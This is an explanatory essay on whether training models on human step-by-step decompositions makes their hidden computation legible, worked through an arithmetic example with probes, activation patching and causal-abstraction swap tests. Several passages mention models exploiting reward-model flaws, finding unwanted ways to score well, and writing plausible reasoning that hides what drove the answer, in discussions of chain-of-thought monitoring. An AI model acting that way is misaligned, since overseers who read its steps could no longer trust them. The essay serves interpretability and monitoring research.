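# Does training models on human decompositions make their internal computation more legible?

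## The question and the background it needs

Developers often train language models on tasks that people have broken into steps, and a model trained this way writes out the steps before it gives its answer. People can read those steps, but it is harder to tell whether the computation inside the network has the same steps, because that computation consists of numbers whose meaning isn't obvious.

Suppose the task is to add a and b, multiply the sum by c, and give the last digit. For 17, 26 and 4, the sum is 43, the product is 172 and the answer is 2. A developer can train a model on only the questions and answers, such as "17, 26, 4" and "2". Or the developer can include the working in each example ("17 + 26 = 43, 43 × 4 = 172, last digit 2") and train the model to write it out before the answer. A human decomposition is a split of a task into subtasks with named intermediate results, made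 by a person or by a pattern that a person set. Here the subtasks are adding, multiplying and taking the last digit. The text that the model produces on the way to its answer is its written steps, or chain of thought.

A network can get the answer without computing the sum of a and b, which is 43. It can use only the last digits, since 7 + 6 ends in 3 and 3 × 4 ends in 2. It can also multiply first and then add, since 68 + 104 is 172. A model that writes "43" correctly must have computed 43 somewhere, but it may not have used that number to get the answer. The computation is legible if a person can say what each part of it does and correctly predict what happens when that part changes. Here that would mean finding the part that holds the sum, changing it from 43 to 44, and seeing the answer change from 2 to 6.

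### How a model computes, and how it reads its own text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state (many papers say "activation").

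Each layer does two things to a hidden state. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feedforward network then transforms what has collected at the position itself. Both add to the vector instead of replacing it. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

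$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1}) + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}$$

where the feedforward term acts on the sum of the other two. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding matrix) converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one output token. For a longer reply, the software appends the new token to the input and runs the network again.

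In the equation, attention at position $i$ covers only that position and earlier ones, and each layer takes its input from the layer directly below. Information therefore moves only from lower layers to higher ones, except through the written text. If the network computes a value at layer 30, layer 5 cannot use it at that position or any later one unless the value is written out, because a token produced at the top of one pass becomes the input at the bottom of the next. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the written steps at some point.

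In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had used the same limit to explain why models of that time did badly at long sums. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. They proposed a "scratchpad", text where the model writes intermediate results that it can attend to later, so that its hidden states no longer have to carry everything.

In the small task, a model that answers at once must do the addition, do the multiplication and find the last digit in a single pass. A model that has already written "43" starts its next pass with 43 in the input, but 17, 26 and 4 are still there too, and attention reaches them just as easily. The model can therefore use its written sum but doesn't have to. The argument from serial depth applies only to problems too long for one pass, and three operations on small numbers are probably not too long for a large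 model. Even for hard problems, Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and they acknowledge that other relevant reasoning may not.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision grades only the final answer, so a model that gets it right receives full credit whatever steps it wrote before. Process supervision trains the model on the steps themselves, either by having it imitate worked solutions or by scoring each step it writes. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network trained on labelled examples to evaluate the first one's output.

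*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with solutions written by people, and measured both wrong final answers and "trace errors", meaning correct answers with at least one wrong step. One model was given five worked examples in its prompt and otherwise learned only from final answers, with an outcome-trained reward model choosing among its solutions. It got 16.6% of final answers wrong, and 12.4% of its correct answers had a faulty step. A model trained to imitate the human solutions, with a step-trained reward model choosing among its solutions, got 14.1% wrong, and only 3.5% of its correct answers had a faulty step. The trace figures are noisy (the 12.4% could be anywhere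 from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to see the error), but overall, supervising steps improved the written steps much more than the answers.

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more labels. A reward model trained on step labels picked the best of many solutions to each problem in a 500-problem test set. Its picks were right on 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of a reward model trained on outcomes. Only the reward model learned from the step labels. The generator, the model that wrote the solutions, was fine-tuned only to teach it the format, using model-written solutions that had reached the right answer. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how step labels affect the internal computation of a model that writes steps.

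Training has since moved partly away from human step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such labels reliable but expensive and hard to scale, and instead trains a model to check steps by rewarding it only for judging final outcomes correctly. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a step-scoring reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws without reasoning any better. Reasoning models, which are trained to work at length before answering, learn mainly from outcomes, and when training uses only outcomes, nobody grades the written steps. So a fluent chain of thought in a current model is not by itself a sign of process supervision, and finding out whether the model had any requires checking how it was trained.

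### Where the decompositions come from

The data that goes under the name of human decomposition contains very different amounts of human work.

*Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) introduced Break, a dataset of 83,978 examples in which crowd workers decomposed questions from ten existing datasets about databases, images and text. "How many states border Colorado?" becomes "return Colorado", "return border states of #1" and "return the number of #2", where #1 and #2 stand for the results of earlier steps. Each step uses one of 13 operations, such as filtering, counting or comparing, and a check of the annotations found 97.4% of them correct. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) notes that Break gives a correct answer only for the main question, not for the intermediate steps. Researchers can use Break to train a model to write a plan, but if they want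 to know whether a network internally holds the list of Colorado's neighbours, they have to get that list from somewhere else.

Worked solutions such as those in GSM8K do give the intermediate values, because the people who wrote them did the sums.

The decompositions in PRM800K, the dataset behind OpenAI's experiment, were written by a model, and people only judged the steps. The dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (wrong or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous), and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and only about 14% of the solutions in the full collection reach a correct answer.

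Algorithm traces need no annotators. To teach the sum 29 + 57, Nye and colleagues wrote out the school method as text, which they called a scratchpad: 9 + 7 is 16, so write 6 and carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 is 8, which gives 86. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without the scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with it improved with size. The same paper trained models on traces of Python programs, which list every line the program runs and the value of every variable after it. Traces are especially suited to studying hidden states, because the correct intermediate result is known at every step and a program can generate unlimited examples. However, they cover only tasks with a known algorithm.

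Finally, models write chains for other models, or for later versions of themselves. In the outcome-only training that Uesato and colleagues ran, the model produced 96 solutions to each problem, then trained on those with the right final answer. People contributed five examples and the answer key. The chains therefore follow a human pattern, but no person checked them, and a chain with a wrong step was kept if its final answer was right.

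### Four tools for looking inside

Reading the written steps takes no special equipment. For hidden states, researchers rely mostly on linear probes, the logit lens, ablation and activation patching.

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a hidden state. For the arithmetic task, a researcher would collect hidden states from thousands of runs, label each with the correct sum, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the sum can be recovered from the state, but not that the network uses it. Ferrando and colleagues and a later survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), both make this point. The probe may also compute the sum itself. If a state holds 17 and 26 separately, the probe can learn to add them. Researchers guard against this by training a second probe on scrambled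 labels and checking that it does much worse.

The logit lens, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) credits to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, needs no training. It applies the network's final unembedding step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and shows which tokens that state is closest to. If "43" ranked first in the middle layers of a model that answers "2" immediately, that would suggest, but not establish, that the model computes the sum along the way. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

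Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head (one of the units that make up a layer's attention), to see what the model can no longer do. Researchers usually set the component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Zeroing can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, and researchers may then learn little from the damage about what the component normally does. Conversely, a component that matters can look dispensable because other components sometimes compensate when it is removed.

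*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts activation patching, which replaces a hidden state, with ablation, which removes it. Patching takes two prompts and three forward passes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The third pass runs the Colosseum prompt again, but with one hidden state copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts, and if it stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

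On the arithmetic task, a researcher who suspects that some state holds the sum could copy in the matching state from a run on 18, 26 and 4. If the suspicion is right, the answer should change from 2 to 6. That alone is weak evidence, since copying a state that holds just the first number would produce the same change. A run on 20, 23 and 4 separates the two possibilities. The sum is still 43, so copying a state that holds only the sum should leave the answer at 2, while copying one that holds the first number should change it to 4 (20 + 26 is 46, and 46 × 4 is 184). These two tests cannot distinguish a state that holds 43 from one that holds only the final 3, because the tens digit of the sum never affects the answer. A probe might find the tens digit, but it could not show that anything depends on it.

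All of this works best on small tasks and short outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that an analysis can find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. It adds that most methods for finding circuits (the components and connections in a network that carry out a particular behaviour) explain the choice of one specific token. Explaining a whole page of reasoning is a much larger task.

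### Why people expected legibility

The case for building AI out of human decompositions predates most of this evidence. Stuhlmüller and Byun set it out in a 2022 post for Ought, a research organisation that was then developing an AI research assistant called Elicit. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based systems, which developers optimise end to end for final results, to process-based systems, which are built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps".

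Ought's argument starts from how people come to trust things they cannot test in advance. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its plan and modules were well understood. Programmers trust an algorithm because they can reason about what each function does and how the functions fit together. If developers could split a long task into short subtasks that each make sense alone, people could demonstrate and check every subtask, and would know what each component was for. Ought expected this to leave less black-box computation and fewer intermediate states that people could not interpret. Its motive was safety. A system optimised for a measured outcome will, once it is capable enough, find unwanted ways to score well, and a system of understood parts might avoid that.

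The post's question-answering example uses separate networks to turn a question into search queries, pull relevant extracts from the results and condense long answers into summaries. Each network is trained independently on human demonstrations or feedback, and a person can read what passes between them. But the post concedes that neural networks are themselves "always in the outcomes-based regime to some extent", because every layer uses whatever matrices make the network as a whole work well. Its example is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, which has separate parts for representing the position, predicting how it will change and choosing moves. Training fits the three together for reward and consistency with each other, so the predicting part, called "dynamics", need not contain any dynamics a person could interpret. The post also warns that end-to-end training can undo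 a decomposition that was meaningful at first. With its concession, the post's argument is reasonable for systems assembled from small networks, but it gives much less reason to expect human steps inside a single large network that has learned to write all the steps itself.

Ivan Vendrov, in a comment on the post, doubted the claim even for assemblies, because it was not clear to him that process-based systems remain easier to reason about as they grow. He thought that if he knew what outcome an ML system was optimised for, and in what environment, he could probably predict its behaviour and failures much better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. Both could fail catastrophically on inputs chosen to break them, but he thought such inputs would probably be easier to generate automatically for the ML system, and so easier to guard against. On this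 view, limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. He seems right that understanding every part of a system does not amount to understanding the whole, as debugging a large program shows. But the narrower hope doesn't depend on understanding the whole, because finding the part that holds the sum lets a person do something they could not do if they knew only the training objective.

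OpenAI brought a version of this expectation to a wider audience when it announced the PRM800K work. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) said that process supervision is "more likely to produce interpretable reasoning" because it encourages the model to follow a process that humans approve. The paper says the same in its discussion of alignment, but neither document tested the claim. OpenAI measured how often a reward model picks a correct solution, and it did not train the generator with step supervision, so there was no effect on the generator to examine. It is plausible that process supervision makes written reasoning more interpretable, and the drop in faulty steps at DeepMind supports this, but in 2023 there was no evidence that it does the same for hidden computation. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned against that reading, noting that, except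 in strictly modular systems, written reasoning does not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

More recent work has drawn attention to the gap between a model's written steps and its computation. Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned that supervising the written steps directly might make them less faithful, meaning a worse description of what produced the answer. They also thought that some forms of process supervision could make models reason more safely, and did not claim to know which effect would matter more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that the newest models' growing ability to work without written steps is already casting doubt on monitoring models by reading those steps. The paper also describes training models to write steps from which a monitor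 can predict their behaviour. This worked across several settings, but it is not yet known how well the gains survive further training.

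## What would count as a yes

Training on human decompositions could make any of three things more legible: the whole system of network and text, a single forward pass, or the weights. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

In the whole system, the parts are the written steps. A person who changes "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 7" in the text might correctly predict how the model will continue, even if nobody knows how the network gets from one line to the next. In a single forward pass, the parts are hidden states, and legibility would mean that one of them holds the sum and that later layers use it. The weights are the numbers set by training, which stay the same for every input. They would be legible if a person could point to the ones that do addition. A network could hold the correct sum in the same hidden state every time but get it from a hundred memorised cases,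 one for each pair of digits, in which case its forward pass would be legible but its weights much less so.

Someone who only wants to monitor a model by reading its text needs the whole system to be legible. Ought hopes to know what each component is for, which is more demanding. Inside a single network, that requires understanding the weights.

### Four possible results

In the arithmetic task with one-digit numbers a, b and c, the answer is the last digit of (a + b) · c. For 2, 3 and 4, the worked text is "2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20, last digit 0". A network trained on such text could end up in any of four conditions.

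The clearest yes would be that the model's internal computation matches the human steps, even when the model has to answer immediately. For example, if a person would first get 5 and then multiply it by 4, one of the model's hidden states would represent 5 and later layers would multiply it by 4.

The model may offload the steps to the text. One pass adds 2 and 3 and writes "5", and a later pass reads "5" and "4", multiplies them, and writes "20". The whole system is legible, and each pass does so little that it is probably easier to analyse. But the sum exists as a step only because the model writes it down, and the network may be unable to do the task without writing.

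The network's internal computation may be modular but divided differently from the written steps. For example, the written steps could add a and b and then multiply by c, while the network computes ac and bc and adds them. A person could learn to read such a network, but the written steps would mislead them about how it works.

The model may also write correct steps but reach the answer through a computation that has no separable parts matching the subtasks. The answer then does not depend on the written steps.

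*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites work that points to each of these conditions. In some models, early layers find an intermediate fact and later layers use it. Some attention heads fetch interim results from the model's earlier text. Some models do arithmetic through many simple feature detectors instead of one step-by-step procedure, and some write plausible reasoning that omits the cue that changed their answer. The survey also describes a model that works directly from the question while it follows the written steps, with the two routes merging in later layers. Several of these conditions can therefore hold in one model at once, so it makes more sense to measure how far each holds than to pick one label.

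### Five tests

A claim that a network's inside matches the human steps should pass five tests, roughly in this order:

1. A researcher can decode the intermediate result from a hidden state.
2. Changing that result changes the answer as the human steps predict.
3. Removing the part that does one subtask leaves the other subtasks working.
4. The same part does the subtask wherever it occurs.
5. No bypass remains, meaning no internal route from question to answer that avoids the intermediate result.

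Decoding, changing the result and looking for a bypass mainly test the forward pass, while separate removal and reuse mainly test the weights.

Decoding comes first because it takes little work and because, if no reasonable probe can find the sum anywhere, there is little point in looking for what uses it. But finding the sum doesn't show that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is a copy of the middle unit. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but setting that unit to any value leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who relied on the probe alone might wrongly conclude that the network adds x and y first and then adds z.

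Each hidden state in a trained network has thousands of dimensions, so there is plenty of room for values like this. Training on written steps makes the problem worse, because the model has to compute the sum to write it, whether or not the answer depends on that sum.

### Causal abstraction and the interchange test

To test for use, a researcher needs a prediction about what a change will do. The theory of causal abstraction supplies one by treating both the human steps and the network as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with a rule for how each depends on others. The human steps here are a model $\mathcal{A}$ with one intermediate variable:

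$$S = a + b, \qquad Y = S \cdot c \bmod 10$$

The network $\mathcal{N}$ is a much larger model whose variables are its individual activations. In the version that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call constructive abstraction, a researcher assigns a separate group of the network's variables to each variable of $\mathcal{A}$ and ignores the rest. A map $\tau$ translates the state of the network into values for a, b, c, S and Y, and a second map $\omega$ translates changes made to the network into changes made to $\mathcal{A}$. The human steps are an abstraction of the network if, for every change $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

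$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)})$$

Changing the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as making the corresponding change to the human steps and running them.

The changes that researchers use in practice are interchange interventions. These are activation patching with the prediction fixed in advance. Call the input under study the base, $x = (a, b, c)$, and a second input the source, $x' = (a', b', c')$. If the location $L$ is supposed to hold the sum, the researcher copies the state at $L$ from the source run into the base run and tests whether

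$$\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = (a' + b') \cdot c \bmod 10$$

for all pairs of inputs. Real networks rarely pass on every pair, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps where the network's output agrees with the prediction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this share as its measure of how faithfully an algorithm describes a network.

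Ordinary accuracy cannot replace interchange accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right output for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. Its interchange accuracy is only 81.25%, because 6 of the 32 possible swaps produce an output that the proposed algorithm does not predict.

### Working the test on (a + b) · c

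In the base run, a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, so the sum is 5, the product is 20 and the answer is 0. The source run uses 5, 2 and 3, so its sum is 7. If location $L$ holds the sum and the network uses it, copying $L$ from the source run into the base run should change the answer from 0 to 8, since 7 × 4 is 28. Other answers are informative too, because each of the likely alternatives would give a different digit with this source.

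| What the copied state holds | Answer after the swap | Working |
|---|---|---|
| The sum a + b | 8 | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| Nothing the answer depends on | 0 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Only a | 2 | (5 + 3) × 4 = 32 |
| Only b | 6 | (2 + 2) × 4 = 16 |
| Only c | 5 | (2 + 3) × 3 = 15 |
| The product ac | 7 | 15 + 12 = 27 |
| The product bc | 4 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| The final answer | 1 | 7 × 3 = 21 |

If the network gets its answer entirely through a bypass, it still answers 0, even if the sum is perfectly decodable at $L$. A network with both a stepwise route and a bypass may answer 8 on some swaps and 0 on others, or produce a third digit when the two routes give different results.

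The network that computes ac + bc is a harder case. It gets 8 + 12 = 20 and answers 0. Because (a + b)c always equals ac + bc, it agrees with the stepwise network on every input, so ordinary testing can't tell the two apart, even though this one never computes a + b. Swaps can tell them apart. Copying a single product gives 7 or 4, and copying both products gives 1.

This works only because the source has a different c. If the source had been 5, 2 and 4, copying both products would have given 20 + 8 = 28 and the answer 8, the same answer as if the network had a sum inside.

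When c is 4, sums of 2 and 7 both give a last digit of 8, so a researcher who wants to know which sum the network holds also needs runs where c is 1, 3, 7 or 9. If all digits are equally likely, a network whose output doesn't change after the swap still scores 27% on interchange accuracy, because the old and new sums often give the same last digit, and always do when c is 0. A score of 40% on this task would therefore be only 13 points above what a network can get with no response to the swap.

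The test can still give one kind of false positive. A location that holds a and b separately, before they are added, also gives 8, because copying both numbers copies their sum. For this reason, every network passes the test at its input layer, including the one that computes ac + bc. To rule this out, a researcher can check whether the state at $L$ is the same for 2 + 3 as for 1 + 4. If a probe can still recover a from that state, the network may not have added the numbers yet.

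The swap test can also be applied to mistakes a network makes on its own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: the state must carry the information, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. If a stepwise network answers 4 for 2, 3 and 4, the state at $L$ might hold 6, since 6 × 4 is 24. Replacing it with a state from another run that holds 5 should then correct the answer.

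### How much translation to allow

Trained networks usually spread a value over many neurons that also carry other information, rather than giving it its own location like the sum in our example so far. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with this by applying a reversible map to the hidden state before the swap and undoing it afterwards. The map is usually a rotation, which changes the axes used to read the state. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. No group of neurons in it matched the expected intermediate variables, but a rotation was enough to reveal them.

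If the map is given enough freedom, though, passing the test no longer shows that the network uses the human steps. Suppose the ac + bc network holds its total, 20, alongside c, which is 4. A map that divides the total by c produces 5. If the researcher replaces the 5 with 7 and undoes the map by multiplying by 4, the network holds 28 and answers 8. The network passes the test (for any c except 0), but the researcher's map computed the sum. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a logic circuit with the same problem. Its internal layout differs from the expected algorithm's, but it gives the right outputs, and a suitable translation makes it match. They leave open whether such a circuit should count as implementing the algorithm. For judging whether training produced human steps, it seems safer to say no, since a person would already need to know to divide by c to find the sum.

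Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on a language task using models with random weights. A researcher should therefore decide which maps to allow before looking at results, and should run the same search for a map on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the score comes from the search rather than the training.

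### Separate parts, reuse and bypasses

Passing the swap test shows that the network uses a value, but not that a distinct set of weights produces it. To test for that, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down: Evidence for Structural Compositionality in Neural Networks* (unrelated to the Break dataset), trained networks to recognise pictures where one shape is inside another and also touches it. They then searched for the smallest set of weights that could detect "inside" alone, and removed it. A network with separate parts should then lose "inside" and keep "touching", while one that has only learned a template for the combination should get equally worse at both.

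On the arithmetic task, removing the weights that add should stop the network from computing 2 + 3 but not 5 × 4. The ac + bc network could also pass this test, since it may have a separate adder and multiplier. Separate removal can distinguish a modular network from a holistic one, but the swap test is needed to show whether the modules follow the human decomposition.

Reuse means that the same adder works in (a + b) · c, in a plain sum and in a word problem about apples. A researcher can test this by removing the weights identified as the adder on one task and checking whether addition fails on the others. In ((a + b) · c) + d, the second addition has to come after the multiplication, so the early layers that added a and b cannot do it in the same pass. Each layer of a transformer normally has its own weights, so the network needs a second adder in a later layer. If the model writes each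 result down, every step starts again from the first layer and one adder can do both additions. Two adders in a single pass therefore don't show that the computation is illegible, and writing out the steps may make reuse possible.

To look for a bypass, the researcher ablates the state that holds the sum, rather than swapping it, and checks whether the network can still answer. If there is no bypass, accuracy should fall to 27% at most, the best possible when knowing only c.

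Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show why the removal test is worth doing even after a successful swap. They looked for a "carry" variable in how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. The ones digits carry in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11, so swapping the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found two dimensions where such swaps worked well. But the model hardly needed those dimensions, since removing them only lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%.

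Their explanation is that the map joined two unrelated directions in the hidden state. Values along one differ between sums with and without a carry, and changing the value along the other moves the answer up or down by ten. Linking them creates a "carry" that controls the output during the experiment but not when the model runs normally. With the same method, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural in another model, although gender doesn't determine verb number in English. Because other components may compensate, they treat the small drop in addition accuracy as strong evidence but not proof.

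### Repeating the test on the written sum

A researcher can run the same swap on the text. Where the model has written "2 + 3 = 5", the researcher changes the 5 to 7, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. Otherwise the model could take its answer from the later line "5 × 4 = 20". A model that uses its written sum should now write "7 × 4 = 28" and answer 8. If it answers 0, it got the answer from 2, 3 and 4, which are still in the prompt.

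An answer of 0 is harder to interpret here than in the hidden-state test. The model may have had a bypass all along, or it may have corrected the false sum 2 + 3 = 7. Pan and colleagues mention models that correct errors internally without changing the written steps. The researcher can reduce this ambiguity by swapping the hidden sum just before the model writes it, so that the model itself produces the "7". If the model then answers 8, a second run can show whether that answer came from the hidden sum or the written one. In this run, the researcher makes the same hidden swap but changes the written "7" back to "5". An answer of 8 would now mean that the hidden value reached the answer without going through the text, and 0 would suggest that the answer depended on the written sum.

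If the model's answer changes to match the edited text, that is good evidence that the whole system is legible at that step, but we learn almost nothing from it about how the network multiplies 7 by 4.

### A fair comparison

Each of these tests describes one network, but "more legible" is a comparison, so the basic experiment needs two. The two networks have the same architecture and starting weights and are trained on the same questions, one with written steps and the other with answers only. The researcher then gives both the same inputs and examines the same point in the computation. If a model has already written "5", a probe that finds 5 in its hidden state may only be detecting that text. The comparison is fairer when both networks must answer immediately after reading the question. A network that relies on writing out its steps will probably do badly under that condition, and that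 result would also be informative.

The two networks also need similar accuracy. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on a difficult logic task with extra examples that labelled the intermediate result for every phrase. It got 88.5% of test questions right with those labels and 54.5% without them. If the network trained with labels had more orderly hidden states, the reason might be that it had learned the task. To control for this, researchers can compare versions saved at points in training where accuracy was equal, or restrict the tests to questions that both networks get right. The architecture has to stay fixed too. In the same work, an older type of network trained with the same phrase labels reached only 46.3% and showed none of the expected internal structure.

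Even a clear difference between the two networks could come from something other than the content of the steps. Worked examples are longer, so the model gets more text to train on and more forward passes before it answers. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which models solved complex tasks after producing only rows of dots. A third network should therefore train on wrong steps, such as sums taken from other questions, with the correct final answer. If its hidden states match the human steps just as well, the content of the human steps did not cause the difference.

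An even better control would be a fourth network trained on a different valid decomposition, such as "2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 4 = 12, 8 + 12 = 20, last digit 0". If the written steps shape the internal computation, the network trained to add first should pass the swap test for a + b and fail it for the two products, and the network trained to multiply first should do the reverse. If both pass for a + b, the task or the architecture leads them to compute the sum, not the written steps. Testing every network for both decompositions also keeps the researcher from searching only for the one they expect.

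Few people judging an existing model can retrain it four times. The closest substitute is to compare it with a version saved before it was trained on steps, testing both in the same way. This comparison is weaker because a large language model has normally been trained on many worked solutions in web text by then, so the earlier version may already show some of the effect of human steps.

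## What training on written steps rewards

The four-network comparison would be unnecessary if training on written steps forced a network to compute in those steps. It doesn't, and the reason lies in the loss, the number that training reduces. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the written steps and $y$ the right answer. In the arithmetic task, $x$ is "2, 3, 4", $c$ is "2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20" and $y$ is 0. A model that learns to answer immediately has the loss

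$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

which falls as the right answer becomes more probable. A model that learns to write the steps first has the loss

$$L_{\text{steps}} = -\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, c)$$

If the network gives the worked text a probability of 0.9 and then gives the answer 0.99, its loss is 0.105 + 0.010, or about 0.115. The first term is a sum over the tokens of $c$. In the usual method, teacher forcing, the network predicts each token from the question and the correct earlier tokens, not from its own earlier output.

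### The loss contains no hidden state

These losses depend only on the probabilities a network gives to the tokens in the training examples, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss even if their hidden states differ. Once a network writes the steps and answers correctly, the loss does not push it further toward following those steps internally.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out in full for a two-layer linear network. Its output is $W_2 W_1 x$ and its hidden state is $W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden state but not the output. They used this kind of freedom to arrange the hidden states for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

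A researcher could undo a change like $Q$ with the reversible maps described in the previous section, so the swap test may still work. Networks can also differ in ways that these maps cannot undo. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and was close to modular. The other learned to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, the standard training method, and its parts were fractured (several disconnected pieces did the same job) and entangled (changing one feature disturbed unrelated ones). No loss computed on the picture could distinguish the two networks. Each network draws only one image, and the extension to large language models is a hypothesis, but the removal and reuse tests check for both fracture and entanglement.

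In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review a theorem that limits this freedom. It applies to models that convert a final hidden state into token probabilities. If two such models give identical probabilities on every input, then under a mild condition their final hidden states are the same up to an invertible linear map. This doesn't hold for nearly identical probabilities, since they constructed pairs of models whose outputs are arbitrarily close but whose final states are far from any linear relation. The theorem also covers only the last hidden state. Just before a model writes the sum "5", that state must make "5" the most probable token, so a researcher should be able to find the sum there, but the loss doesn't require later computation to use it.

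### The question stays visible

The answer term, $-\log p(y \mid x, c)$, depends on the question as well as the steps. Since the question determines the answer, a network can bring this term to zero while ignoring $c$ altogether. A network that reads the last digit of the "20" it has just written therefore has the same loss on every training example as one that works out the answer again from 2, 3 and 4. Editing the written steps could tell them apart, but the training data contain no edited steps. (Some methods hide the question from the answering step to rule out the second network.)

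Copying a digit is much easier than redoing the sum, so a trained network probably does read its text here. That ease can cause a different problem. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calls it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. In the paper's task, the model is given a map with several paths leading out from a start point and has to write the only one that reaches the goal. A person would trace the path back from the goal and write it in reverse. Under teacher forcing, however, the network is given the correct path so far, and it can predict almost every next point by finding the one link that leads onward. Only the first choice requires looking ahead, and once the network has learned this shortcut, the other points provide no training signal for that choice. Transformers failed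 at this task even on new maps of the same kind as those in training. The training text gave the correct steps but not the planning needed to find them, and training on it didn't produce that planning.

### Limited depth

Some pressures outside the loss favour small steps, including the fixed number of layers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model gets the shuffled links of two chains and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that starts there. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for chains of every length, but a single-layer transformer can do it if it writes out each point on the way.

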